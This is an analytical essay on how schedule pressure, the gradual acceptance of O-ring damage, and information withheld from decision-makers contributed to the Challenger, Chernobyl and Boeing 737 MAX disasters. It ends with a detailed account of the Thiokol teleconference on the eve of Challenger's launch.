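Competition from Airbus made delay expensive for Boeing, which responded with promises, milestones and countdown clocks. Because Boeing set these deadlines itself, an engineer who wanted more time had to argue with Boeing's managers, just as a NASA engineer had to argue with NASA's. This makes it difficult to separate pressure from a rival and pressure from internal deadlines by looking at what employees experienced.

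Managers have more control over internal deadlines than over pressure from a rival company. When NASA cut its flight targets, it relieved some of the pressure on its staff, though the cut was embarrassing and raised the cost per flight. If Boeing had delayed its first 737 MAX deliveries by a year, Airbus would have had another year to win customers. Boeing could have avoided that disadvantage only if Airbus had waited too, or if airlines and regulators had demanded the same extra work from both companies. Competing AI developers face the same difficulty.

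Even so, Boeing could have afforded some delay. American had split its order between Boeing and Airbus, and by March 2017 Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. The company later survived much larger losses. In January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, and by that September the MAX had been grounded for 18 months. Delaying certification by a few months to work on MCAS would almost certainly have cost less. But Boeing's managers could see what a late delivery would cost, and they did not expect the crashes.

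A delay would have hurt Boeing and NASA, while passengers and astronauts bore most of the danger of going ahead. Having others bear the danger does not explain Chernobyl, where the control room staff were in danger themselves and stood to lose only a test by stopping. They probably went ahead because they did not understand how dangerous the reactor had become, and a deadline cannot explain why they did not understand it.

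Three cases are not enough to show whether a rival or an internal deadline is the more dangerous source of pressure. Only Boeing was mainly responding to a rival, and it also differed from the other two in technology, regulator and period. All three cases were chosen because they ended in disaster. Airbus was competing just as hard and had also put new engines on an old design, so rivalry alone cannot explain a fault like MCAS's. A fair test would include projects that faced similar pressure and either waited or finished safely.

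An organisation can put itself under severe schedule pressure without a competitor forcing it to. This narrower conclusion needs only one good example, and NASA's flight targets provide it. Chernobyl would be a purer example, but only if Macleod is right about why Unit 4 started when it did.

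## How O-ring damage came to be accepted

The flight schedule gave NASA a reason to keep launching, but before each flight engineers still had to conclude that the boosters were safe. Thiokol had designed the field joint on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. By January 1986, the company and NASA expected gas to burn some of the rings and had a numerical limit for how much burning they would tolerate.

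### A joint that opened

Thiokol modelled its booster on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, whose joints had a good record with a single O-ring. Thiokol added a second ring and lengthened the tang to make room for it, which made the joint bend more easily. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fit tightly together and shielded the ring. Thiokol's joint had only putty in front of the rings, so the rings had to withstand the full gas pressure.

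In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The company expected the tang and clevis to bend towards each other and squeeze the rings. Instead they bent apart, which engineers called joint rotation, and opened a gap of up to about 0.052 inches (1.3 mm) at the primary ring. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, the rings leaked only in the last few of 20 cycles of pressure and release. Thiokol blamed the leaks on the repetition and took the earlier cycles as proof that the joint was sound.

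Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the joint was defective and recommended redesigning the tang in October 1977. He then wrote two memos, which his superior John Miller signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, added that the secondary ring could lose contact with the steel altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received the memos.

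Marshall's managers had some evidence for their view. By late 1980 Thiokol had fired seven full-size motors on the ground without a leak. But engineers had crawled inside the test motors beforehand and packed extra putty into any gaps, so the firings did not show how well the putty would protect the rings in flight.

### Losing the backup

In November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R. The "1" meant that its complete failure could destroy the shuttle, and the "R" meant that it had a redundant part, the secondary ring. But according to the entry that gave this rating, nobody could verify this backup once the motor had reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

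A year later, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring that was 0.280 inches thick. No field joint recovered from a later flight showed deeper erosion of its primary ring. Thiokol traced the damage to a hole in the putty, which had focused the gas into a jet. Marshall did not mention the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight or record it in its problem-tracking system.

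Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring. On 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1, which meant that the failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such a system to be "fail-safe", able to suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. The joint no longer met that requirement, so NASA granted a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two managers told the Commission that the waiver's purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this.

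Managers still believed that the joint usually had a backup. They reasoned that if the primary ring failed immediately, gas would reach the secondary ring before the joint had opened much, and the secondary would seal. They thought the joint would be unprotected only if its dimensions were unfavorable and the primary failed later. This reasoning was reasonable for many possible failures, but the fail-safe rule applied to the unlikely ones too.

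NASA already had a possible remedy. In May 1982 it chose the company Hercules to develop a lighter booster case, partly because the Hercules design had a steel lip that stopped the joint from spreading. Marshall's engineers discussed adding the lip to the existing boosters but decided to wait for tests of the new case, which had its first full-scale firing in October 1984.

### A margin of 0.005 inches

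After the tenth flight, in February 1984, erosion was found in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, which connects the motor to its exhaust nozzle. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a primary ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches removed had still sealed. Marshall concluded from these two numbers that the damage was no reason to delay future launches.

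The idea of a maximum had some physical basis. If the primary ring sealed, gas flowed through a hole in the putty only until it had filled the small space in front of the ring, and the burning stopped when the flow did.

Estimating the depth of erosion was harder. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that Thiokol's model assumed erosion varied with heat to the power 0.58. The engineers had chosen that exponent to fit data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice or half the values on the fitted curve. If the real erosion could also be twice the calculated depth, a prediction of 0.090 inches could mean 0.180. Thiokol called its analysis conservative, so the 0.090 may already have included some allowance for error. Even so, the margin was only 0.005 inches, or less than 6 per cent.

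Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later claimed a wider margin. Another test ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and the worst damage to a field joint in flight was 0.053 inches. He described the ratio as a factor of two and a half. NASA officials also spoke of "a safety factor of three", because the erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a test ring fail.

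Feynman objected that this was not a safety factor. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times the expected load, in case a load is heavier than expected or the steel has a flaw. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode. The laboratory tests showed how much damage a ring could survive, but a margin also depends on how much damage the next flight will do. Nobody could put a reliable limit on that, because nobody fully understood why gas burned some rings badly and left others undamaged.

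A ring cut before a test also differed from one that burned while it was sealing. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the second case as a race between erosion and sealing when he explained the damage from a January 1985 flight. That flight was the coldest until then, and gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable. At the next top-level review, Marshall gave "redundancy" as one reason for accepting it, more than two years after removing the "R" from the joint's rating.

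### The leak check

After assembling a joint, crews pumped nitrogen between the two rings to check that they sealed. They first used 50 pounds per square inch (psi), but the putty alone could withstand that and hide a faulty ring. NASA raised the pressure to 100 psi and then, from the tenth flight, to 200 psi for the field joints. This was enough to blow through the putty and expose a faulty ring, but it left holes through which hot gas could reach even a sound ring.

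Inspectors found damage in a field joint on one of nine flights before the change to 200 psi, and on more than half of flights afterwards. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent at 50 psi to 56 per cent at 100 psi and 88 per cent at 200 psi.

These figures come from few flights, and the last is seven flights out of eight. NASA had also switched to a different putty in the summer of 1983, because the manufacturer had stopped making the original. The new putty was harder to pack and gave less protection, so the higher pressure may not account for the whole increase. But the explanation also had other support. Thiokol found no erosion in small-scale tests without putty, and Mulloy and Brian Russell of Thiokol told the Commission that they had known the check could contribute to the damage.

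They kept the higher pressure because a ring that could not seal was a worse danger than a hole in the putty. That choice was defensible as long as they kept the joint. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, suggested studying whether the joint needed putty at all. NASA headquarters soon asked for a formal review of the joints by the end of May, but it did not receive the full answer until August 1985, after eight more flights.

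### The ring that broke the model

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched that April. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had burned 0.171 inches into it. The secondary ring had sealed but lost 0.032 inches. The damage to the primary ring was nearly twice the model's supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, which a newer version had lowered to 0.070.

Mulloy explained that the calculated limit applied only if the primary ring sealed. When it did not, the gas had a second space to fill, so it flowed for longer and burned away more rubber. The calculation therefore left out the main danger, which was that the primary ring would fail to seal.

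Thiokol and Marshall decided that this ring had been faulty from the start and that the 100 psi leak check had missed the fault. They raised the leak-check pressure for nozzle joints to 200 psi. They may have been right about the ring, but they kept the calculation for the field joints. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that because the analysis had failed for one joint, they should have doubted it for the other. He replied that the field joints already had the 200 psi check.

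The secondary ring's success gave little assurance about the field joints either, because those joints opened more than the stiffer nozzle joints. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in July that if the primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, the secondary might not save the shuttle.

A computer model called ORING reassured Thiokol because it predicted that gas was unlikely to burn through a sealed primary ring. *The Challenger Accident* points out that the model was based on flights and tests that had not ended in catastrophe, so it naturally provided no proof of a hazard. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that only five of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints had eroded, and that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a better design. Mulloy changed his mind after the accident, saying that if engineers had made one fatal error of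 judgement, it was accepting the damage from the April flight.

### The launch constraint

In July 1985 Mulloy, at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Under Marshall's definition, this barred a launch until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights. He thought it required him to show at each readiness review that the latest damage was within past experience. Senior managers outside Marshall apparently did not know about the constraint, and it did not cover the field joints, one of which failed on *Challenger*.

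In December, Marshall's engineering director wanted fewer open problems. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring entries, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger*'s launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had waived the constraint for *Challenger* too, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

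### Deviance within the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she summarises how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings became routine.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its rules, and the Commission's report seemed to describe one. At the National Archives she concluded that the Commission had misunderstood the technical language of NASA's managers, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. She came to see the accident as a mistake that NASA's normal way of working had produced. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explains that insiders can come to accept behaviour that outsiders would see as deviant.

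NASA's rules required a fail-safe joint but allowed waivers, so the 1983 waiver let managers fly a joint that was not fail-safe while still obeying the rules. In readiness reviews, engineers compared new damage with damage that earlier reviews had accepted, instead of with the original requirement of no damage, so each step looked small. By December 1985, Mulloy was reporting "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters even though flight 61-B had come back with eroded rings. He later explained that erosion no longer counted as an anomaly because everyone expected it.

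NASA did not follow every rule. For instance, its procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and Marshall apparently did not. Occasional lapses do little to weaken Vaughan's theory, which only requires that the main decisions went through accepted channels. But the theory describes what the group formally accepted better than what each member believed, because some engineers never regarded the damage as normal. Ray and Miller objected for years, and by the end of 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. However, Ebeling admitted that he had not told the right people, and the critics at Marshall had stopped short of recommending that the shuttle not fly.

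The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 followed a similar pattern. Foam from the external tank had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat this as an acceptable risk before a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. The official investigation reached conclusions much like Vaughan's, but it does not independently confirm them, because Vaughan worked for the investigation board and wrote a chapter of its report.

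### What past success could show

Feynman was more interested in whether NASA's reasoning was sound than in how it had become normal. He compared flying with eroded O-rings to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot gives little reassurance about the next.

Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last did not show which estimate was right, because a run of 24 successes was likely under both. Its probability is 0.99 to the power 24, or about 79 per cent, if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and 99.98 per cent if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

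Other evidence supported the engineers. Of about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

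He linked the weakening of standards directly to the schedule. Engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, so people altered the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, to certify flights in time. He found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had at first seemed to follow the aviation regulator's practice of approving an engine for only half the time that two samples had run without failing. Any cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. After blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure.

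The programmers who worked on the shuttle's flight software kept their standards high despite constant requests for changes to suit new cargoes. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and any error it found led to a careful inquiry. Schedule pressure did not, then, weaken standards everywhere in the programme. But managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests too, arguing that such expensive checking was unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman urged NASA to resist.

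## How knowledge of the hazard failed to reach those who decided

The officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch knew much less about the O-ring erosion than the managers below them who had accepted it, because information was lost as it passed up through NASA's layers of management. Chernobyl's operators did not know that an emergency shutdown could raise the reactor's power. Its designers did, but Soviet officials kept some of that knowledge secret. Boeing delivered the 737 MAX without describing MCAS to airlines and pilots, in order to protect a selling point.

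### NASA's four levels of review

Before each flight, four levels of the shuttle programme certified in turn that the vehicle was ready. At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified their own hardware in writing. At Level III, managers at NASA's centres reviewed the contractors' work, and Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall was responsible for the boosters. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston, headed Level II. Jesse Moore chaired the Level I review for NASA headquarters about two weeks before launch.

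Each level relied on the one below to decide what to pass on. On 9 January 1986 Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol certified *Challenger*'s boosters without mentioning the O-rings, and the endorsement he and Mulloy signed on 15 January did not mention them either. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reference to the problem in several inches of readiness papers. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about Mulloy's launch constraint or his waivers.

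Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-rings and that the readiness reviews would prove it. He was partly right. Headquarters had heard about the erosion in 1985, but from people who thought it was under control. That July, Moore learned that both rings in a nozzle joint had eroded on the April flight. Marshall's managers told him that a higher leak-check pressure would reduce or eliminate the damage. According to the Commission, apparently nobody told him that the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, or that crews had already used it on four nozzle joints and all four had eroded. Nobody reminded him, either, that the field joint, unlike the nozzle joint, officially had no backup.

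Outdated paperwork added to the confusion. In 1982 Marshall removed the "R", for "redundant", from the field joint's rating, but most problem reports continued to show it. One tracking system still listed the joint as redundant on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

NASA had also cut back what Level III had to report. Until 1983, project managers had to tell Level II about every problem and trend affecting flight-critical hardware. That March, NASA limited the requirement to hardware that several projects shared and the connections between their hardware. A fault inside the booster, such as a leaking field joint, no longer had to be reported. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, but the only copy sent to Johnson Space Center, where Aldrich worked, went to an engineer in the flight control division.

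Marshall could still have reported the erosion through a separate procedure for faults found in flight. A 1981 letter required project managers to present such faults to a Level II board. Its attached example came from the test flights, so managers may have thought the instruction lapsed when NASA declared the shuttle operational. The Commission found the rules scattered across many documents, with little agreement on which applied.

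On the day before the launch, the warning about the O-rings went no higher than Marshall's managers. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, showers and fire-suppression system, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. About half an hour later, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss how the cold might affect them. At 5:45 p.m. the engineers presented their concerns to Marshall in a first telephone call. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, thought they were recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions. He described their concerns to Marshall's director but, as he later confirmed, decided not to raise them with Level II.

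### NASA's safety staff

NASA employed safety, reliability and quality staff to catch what the project managers missed. Nobody thought to invite them to the final teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team. The Commission noticed their absence only after many hours of testimony in which no witness mentioned them.

NASA had few safety staff. The Chief Engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job. At Marshall, the number of safety staff fell as the flight rate rose, apparently because NASA thought that "routine" operations needed less checking. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA had intended it only for the development and test phases. When its chairman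 retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that did not take over its work.

The remaining staff lacked independence. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that Bunn's staff checked. His office did not analyse the sharp rise in O-ring damage after the ninth flight. Bunn said afterwards that anyone who had assembled the figures properly would have seen the pattern at once.

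The Commission thought that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. It is less clear that inviting a safety officer to the teleconference would have done so. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the 1983 cut in reporting, and Bunn admitted that his staff had kept giving the joint the wrong rating. An officer who relied on their reports could have joined the call believing the secondary ring was a working backup.

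### What the shutdown rods did at Chernobyl

The RBMK's designers attached graphite to its control rods to keep water from filling the space a raised rod left. Water absorbs neutrons, so it would have reduced the effect of raising the rod. But the graphite also caused the positive scram effect, in which a fully raised rod pushed water out of the bottom of the core as it came down and sped up the reaction there. The absorber entering at the top did not reliably slow the reaction at the bottom, because the two halves of the core were so loosely linked.

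A rod already more than a metre or so into the core did not have this fault, because its graphite had pushed the water out of the bottom, so operators had to keep enough rods partly inserted. The measure for this was the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorbing effect of the rods in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. The Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published cited calculations, made after the accident, that an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly with a margin of about 30 rods. With 15 rods it had only a small effect in the first six seconds, and with seven it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. Engineers later calculated that Unit 4's margin had been eight rods just before the test.

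The operating procedures required staff to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to 15 rods. But the procedures treated the margin as a way to keep power evenly distributed through the core, and left it off their list of important operating parameters. The designers had provided no alarm or automatic shutdown for a low margin. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

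The rule was also counterintuitive, as Muellner (2019) points out in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*. A rod outside the core can still be inserted to slow the reaction, so having more rods outside seems safer. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, later wrote that if the rule was meant to protect the reactor, an upper limit on the margin would have seemed more natural than a lower one.

Even an operator who obeyed the rule could have been in danger. A shutdown worked quickly only if the rods' absorbing tips were already far enough into the core for a small movement to slow the reaction. The IAEA noted that the staff apparently thought 15 rods' worth of absorber was enough however they arranged the rods.

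### What the designers told the plants

Physicists measured the positive scram effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it during start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded less than two and a half years later. On 23 December 1983, the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the RBMK's science, warned that an emergency shutdown could increase the reaction if power had first dropped by half. It added that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

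In February 1984 the chief designer's institute wrote to every plant with an RBMK. It said it intended to let plants fully raise no more than 150 rods, out of 211 in a reactor like Unit 4, and to require the rest to be at least half a metre into the core. Nobody added these limits to the operating procedures, and the designers did not correct the rods. The IAEA reported that people widely believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, and concluded that the problem was apparently forgotten.

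The designers had not kept the effect entirely secret. They had told the plants by letter that a restriction was coming, but they did not follow up. Operators worked from the procedures, which the letter left unchanged, so it gave them no protection. The proposed limit might not have been enough either, since the Soviet commission calculated that a reactor could comply with it while its margin was as low as three to five rods.

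Secrecy is easier to show in an earlier accident. In November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission set up the following year evidently suspected the design, because it recommended more work on the effect of steam and on whether the emergency shutdown was adequate. According to the Soviet commission, the people in charge of running RBMKs never learned the real causes. By 1980 the design institute also knew that a low reactivity margin made the reactor more prone to speed up as steam formed, but Chernobyl's operators did not know this.

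Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, so no independent regulator could have forced the designers to share what they knew. One of the RBMK's scientific managers later blamed a habit formed on military reactors, where years without an accident had persuaded the designers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. But the designers did not give operators the information needed to make the instructions correct.

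Soviet officials remained secretive after the explosion. In Vienna in August 1986, their experts blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the positive scram effect. Western analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from steam alone and suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The IAEA, which had largely accepted the first account, shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design in 1992. The silence in Vienna is weaker evidence of why the operators had not been told about the effect before the accident, because by then officials had a disaster to answer for.

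### MCAS and the delegated regulator

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the MCAS software could move the stabiliser each time it activated, from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 by the commonly reported figures. It did so when extending MCAS to low speeds, where a larger movement is needed for the same effect. Since MCAS could activate repeatedly, a faulty sensor could cause it to move the stabiliser further still.

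Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and a worse rating requires stronger protection. Boeing reportedly rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after increasing the software's power. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about four seconds. A rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out a design in which one failed vane could cause an accident.

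In Boeing's own "catastrophic" simulator trial, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, which should have cast doubt on that assumption. Although one slow response doesn't show how most pilots would react, it was a good reason to test more crews, because a test pilot in a simulator is probably more prepared for trouble than an airline crew just after take-off.

Some of this knowledge did not spread far even within Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that the software did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. At least part of the failure resembled NASA's, in that a senior person approved a system whose dangers people below him understood better.

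Boeing's silence towards pilots was more deliberate. It kept MCAS out of their material and rejected an indicator light for the system. Boeing concealed MCAS for a commercial purpose, to avoid extra training, but this does not show that the people involved thought the aircraft was dangerous. If they believed that any trained pilot would quickly correct an MCAS fault, they could have regarded the omission as harmless.

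The FAA might have discovered the problem itself, but it left much of the checking to Boeing employees under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Beth Pasztor, vice president for safety and compliance at Boeing's airliner division, was also the programme's lead administrator there. The FAA had its own office to oversee Boeing, but the committee found conflicts of interest and fragmented oversight of MCAS, and called the agency's supervision "grossly insufficient".

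Delegation makes practical sense, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and no regulator could repeat all their work. But it works only if those engineers report what they find to the regulator, even when their employer would rather they did not. Boeing's delegates, like Bunn at Marshall, worked for the organisation whose product they were checking.

### What schedule pressure explains

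One way to judge the role of schedule pressure is to ask what would have changed if each organisation had had an extra year.

NASA would probably have benefited most from a slower schedule. Its safety director at Johnson said he had proposed the 1983 cut in reporting to streamline the system for the shuttle's operational phase. The plan to fly more often thus helped justify telling senior managers less when there was more to tell them. More time between flights would also have given Bunn's staff a better chance to notice the rise in O-ring damage. But time alone would not have made Mulloy report a danger he believed he had under control, and Reinartz did not call Aldrich even though he had several hours to do so.

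At Chernobyl, an extra year would probably have changed little. The designers had had more than two years since the discovery at Ignalina, and there is no evidence that a deadline stopped them from adding a limit on how many control rods could be raised to the procedures. After the explosion, they announced the main corrections within six weeks. The Soviet commission did find that the industry put electricity production ahead of safety, which may have made designers and ministries reluctant to restrict or alter working reactors. But that does not explain why officials withheld the causes of the Leningrad accident, since telling operators about them would not have reduced production.

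With a later delivery date, Boeing would have had more time to reconsider the rating of MCAS and test pilots' reactions. It would still have had a motive to conceal the software by keeping it out of the manuals, because it had promised that pilots could avoid simulator training, which would have cost airlines as much in 2018 as in 2017. Schedule pressure probably mattered more if anyone thought of correcting the omission late in development, when describing MCAS fully could have reopened the question of training and delayed deliveries.

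## How objections were overridden

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA's booster managers about the cold. They argued their case for about two hours, and then their own company recommended a launch. Most of the evidence is testimony that the participants gave a month later, when each had reason to defend his own part.

### The recommendation not to launch

That afternoon Robert Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, about a forecast low of 18°F (−8°C). McDonald asked that Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, take charge, because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to decide. He also asked the engineers to name and justify the lowest temperature at which they would launch.

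After the first call to Marshall at 5:45 p.m., the engineers hurriedly prepared fourteen charts, some by hand, and faxed them to Marshall and Kennedy. The main teleconference began at about 8:45, half an hour late. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, took part from Alabama. Lawrence Mulloy was at Kennedy with McDonald and Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior.

Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the sealing of the joint by thickening its grease and hardening the primary O-ring. Pushing the hardened ring into the gap would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He thought the secondary ring was a reliable backup for the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, a doubtful one until 330, and probably useless after that. If the cold delayed the primary ring for too long, both rings might fail to seal. When asked to quantify the effect, he said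 he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been seeking more data on cold rings since October, but test machines had broken down and other work had taken priority.

Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, and Thiokol expected them to be at about 29°F. The limit was open to challenge because 53°F was only the ring temperature on the coldest flight so far, which had also had the worst blow-by (gas passing a ring before it seals). Thiokol's charts showed that test motors had fired without blow-by at 47 to 52°F, although workers had repaired the putty in those motors beforehand. Reinartz said he had understood that the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F. McDonald later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F.

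### What Marshall's managers replied

Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told Mulloy that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch over the company's objection. He testified that his words were "somewhat appalled" and that he was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He thought that the questioning was no harsher than in many earlier reviews and that everyone was free to speak.

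Mulloy's best-known reply, as others reported it, was "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He said the quotation was out of context, though he might have used some of those words. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints and had flown 24 times without one. Thiokol was now proposing one on the eve of a launch, and it might ground the shuttle until April. Mulloy wanted to know whether the data justified that.

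This was a fair question about a permanent rule, but NASA could have delayed *Challenger* and argued about the rule afterwards. Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy thought morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald suggested launching later the same day, but NASA staff told him they had already rejected this because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas. Thiokol expected the rings to reach only 38°F by 2 p.m., so a few hours' delay would not have met its temperature limit anyway.

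Mulloy also had technical objections. Blow-by had occurred on a flight at 75°F, and he saw no clear link with temperature. NASA had accepted in 1982 that the joint might depend on one ring, and he thought nothing in Thiokol's charts changed the reasoning for that decision. He cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. But the metal parts in those tests did not move apart as they did in a real joint, so the tests did not address Boisjoly's worry that a ring would respond too slowly to seal a widening gap.

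### The caucus

McDonald then made a remark that probably hurt his own side. He said that cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, because the leak check pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary to the right side. He wanted Thiokol to consider this when choosing a safe temperature. Some listeners took it as an argument for launching, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused. Jerry Mason, who ran Thiokol's operations in Utah, told the Commission that this remark, more than NASA's reaction, had prompted the company to ask for a private discussion. At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster requested a five-minute caucus, which lasted about thirty minutes.

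Mason opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening. In *Telecon Meeting*, a later written account, Boisjoly adds that Mason quietly asked the other managers whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Cal Wiggins, the head of the space division, agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers.

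Mason said that nobody could calculate how much the cold would slow the primary ring, so somebody had to use judgement. Kilminster understood the remark about hats in much the same way, and all four managers had technical backgrounds. Mason said he had left the engineers out of the poll because he knew they would not be unanimous. He believed that at least two of them supported a launch, but he conceded that none had said they had changed their minds. When the Commission's chairman asked whether the remark had put pressure on a subordinate, Mason said he hoped not, but that people could interpret it that way.

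The managers relied partly on tests in which a ring had sealed after losing three times as much rubber as on the coldest flight. Boisjoly agreed that there was enough margin against such erosion, but questioned whether a cold ring would seal at all before the gas destroyed it. The managers also counted on the secondary ring to seal if the primary was slow. Sally Ride objected that the joint's official rating did not allow them to treat the secondary as a backup. Mason replied that they had considered how the joint behaved in the first moments of ignition, and that nobody had brought up the rating.

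Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked Mason why Thiokol could not have waited a day. Mason said they would not have gained more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna replied. Mason had thought of delay as time for more analysis, but it could also have made the joint warmer.

Mason testified that he felt some pressure, but no more than usual, and that nobody discussed the schedule during the caucus. He also said Thiokol took pride in having supported every launch and wanted to continue. Boisjoly told the Commission he felt that the managers were under a lot of pressure and had made "a very tough decision". Asked where the pressure came from, he said he had felt it in NASA's comments on the call, but could not speak for the managers. In his later account, he calls the caucus unethical and blames "intense customer intimidation". His more cautious testimony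 to the Commission is probably the better guide to what he thought at the time.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. He acknowledged that the rings would be 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that they would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might pass the primary ring, but said that *Challenger*'s motors would not differ significantly from those of that flight. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly points out that NASA's managers had closely questioned the advice to wait but accepted the advice to launch without probing questions. This difference is stronger evidence of what they wanted than any single remark.

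### Who had to prove what

NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that Marshall had always held Thiokol to this standard, but that on this evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would not work and could not find it. He realised only several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

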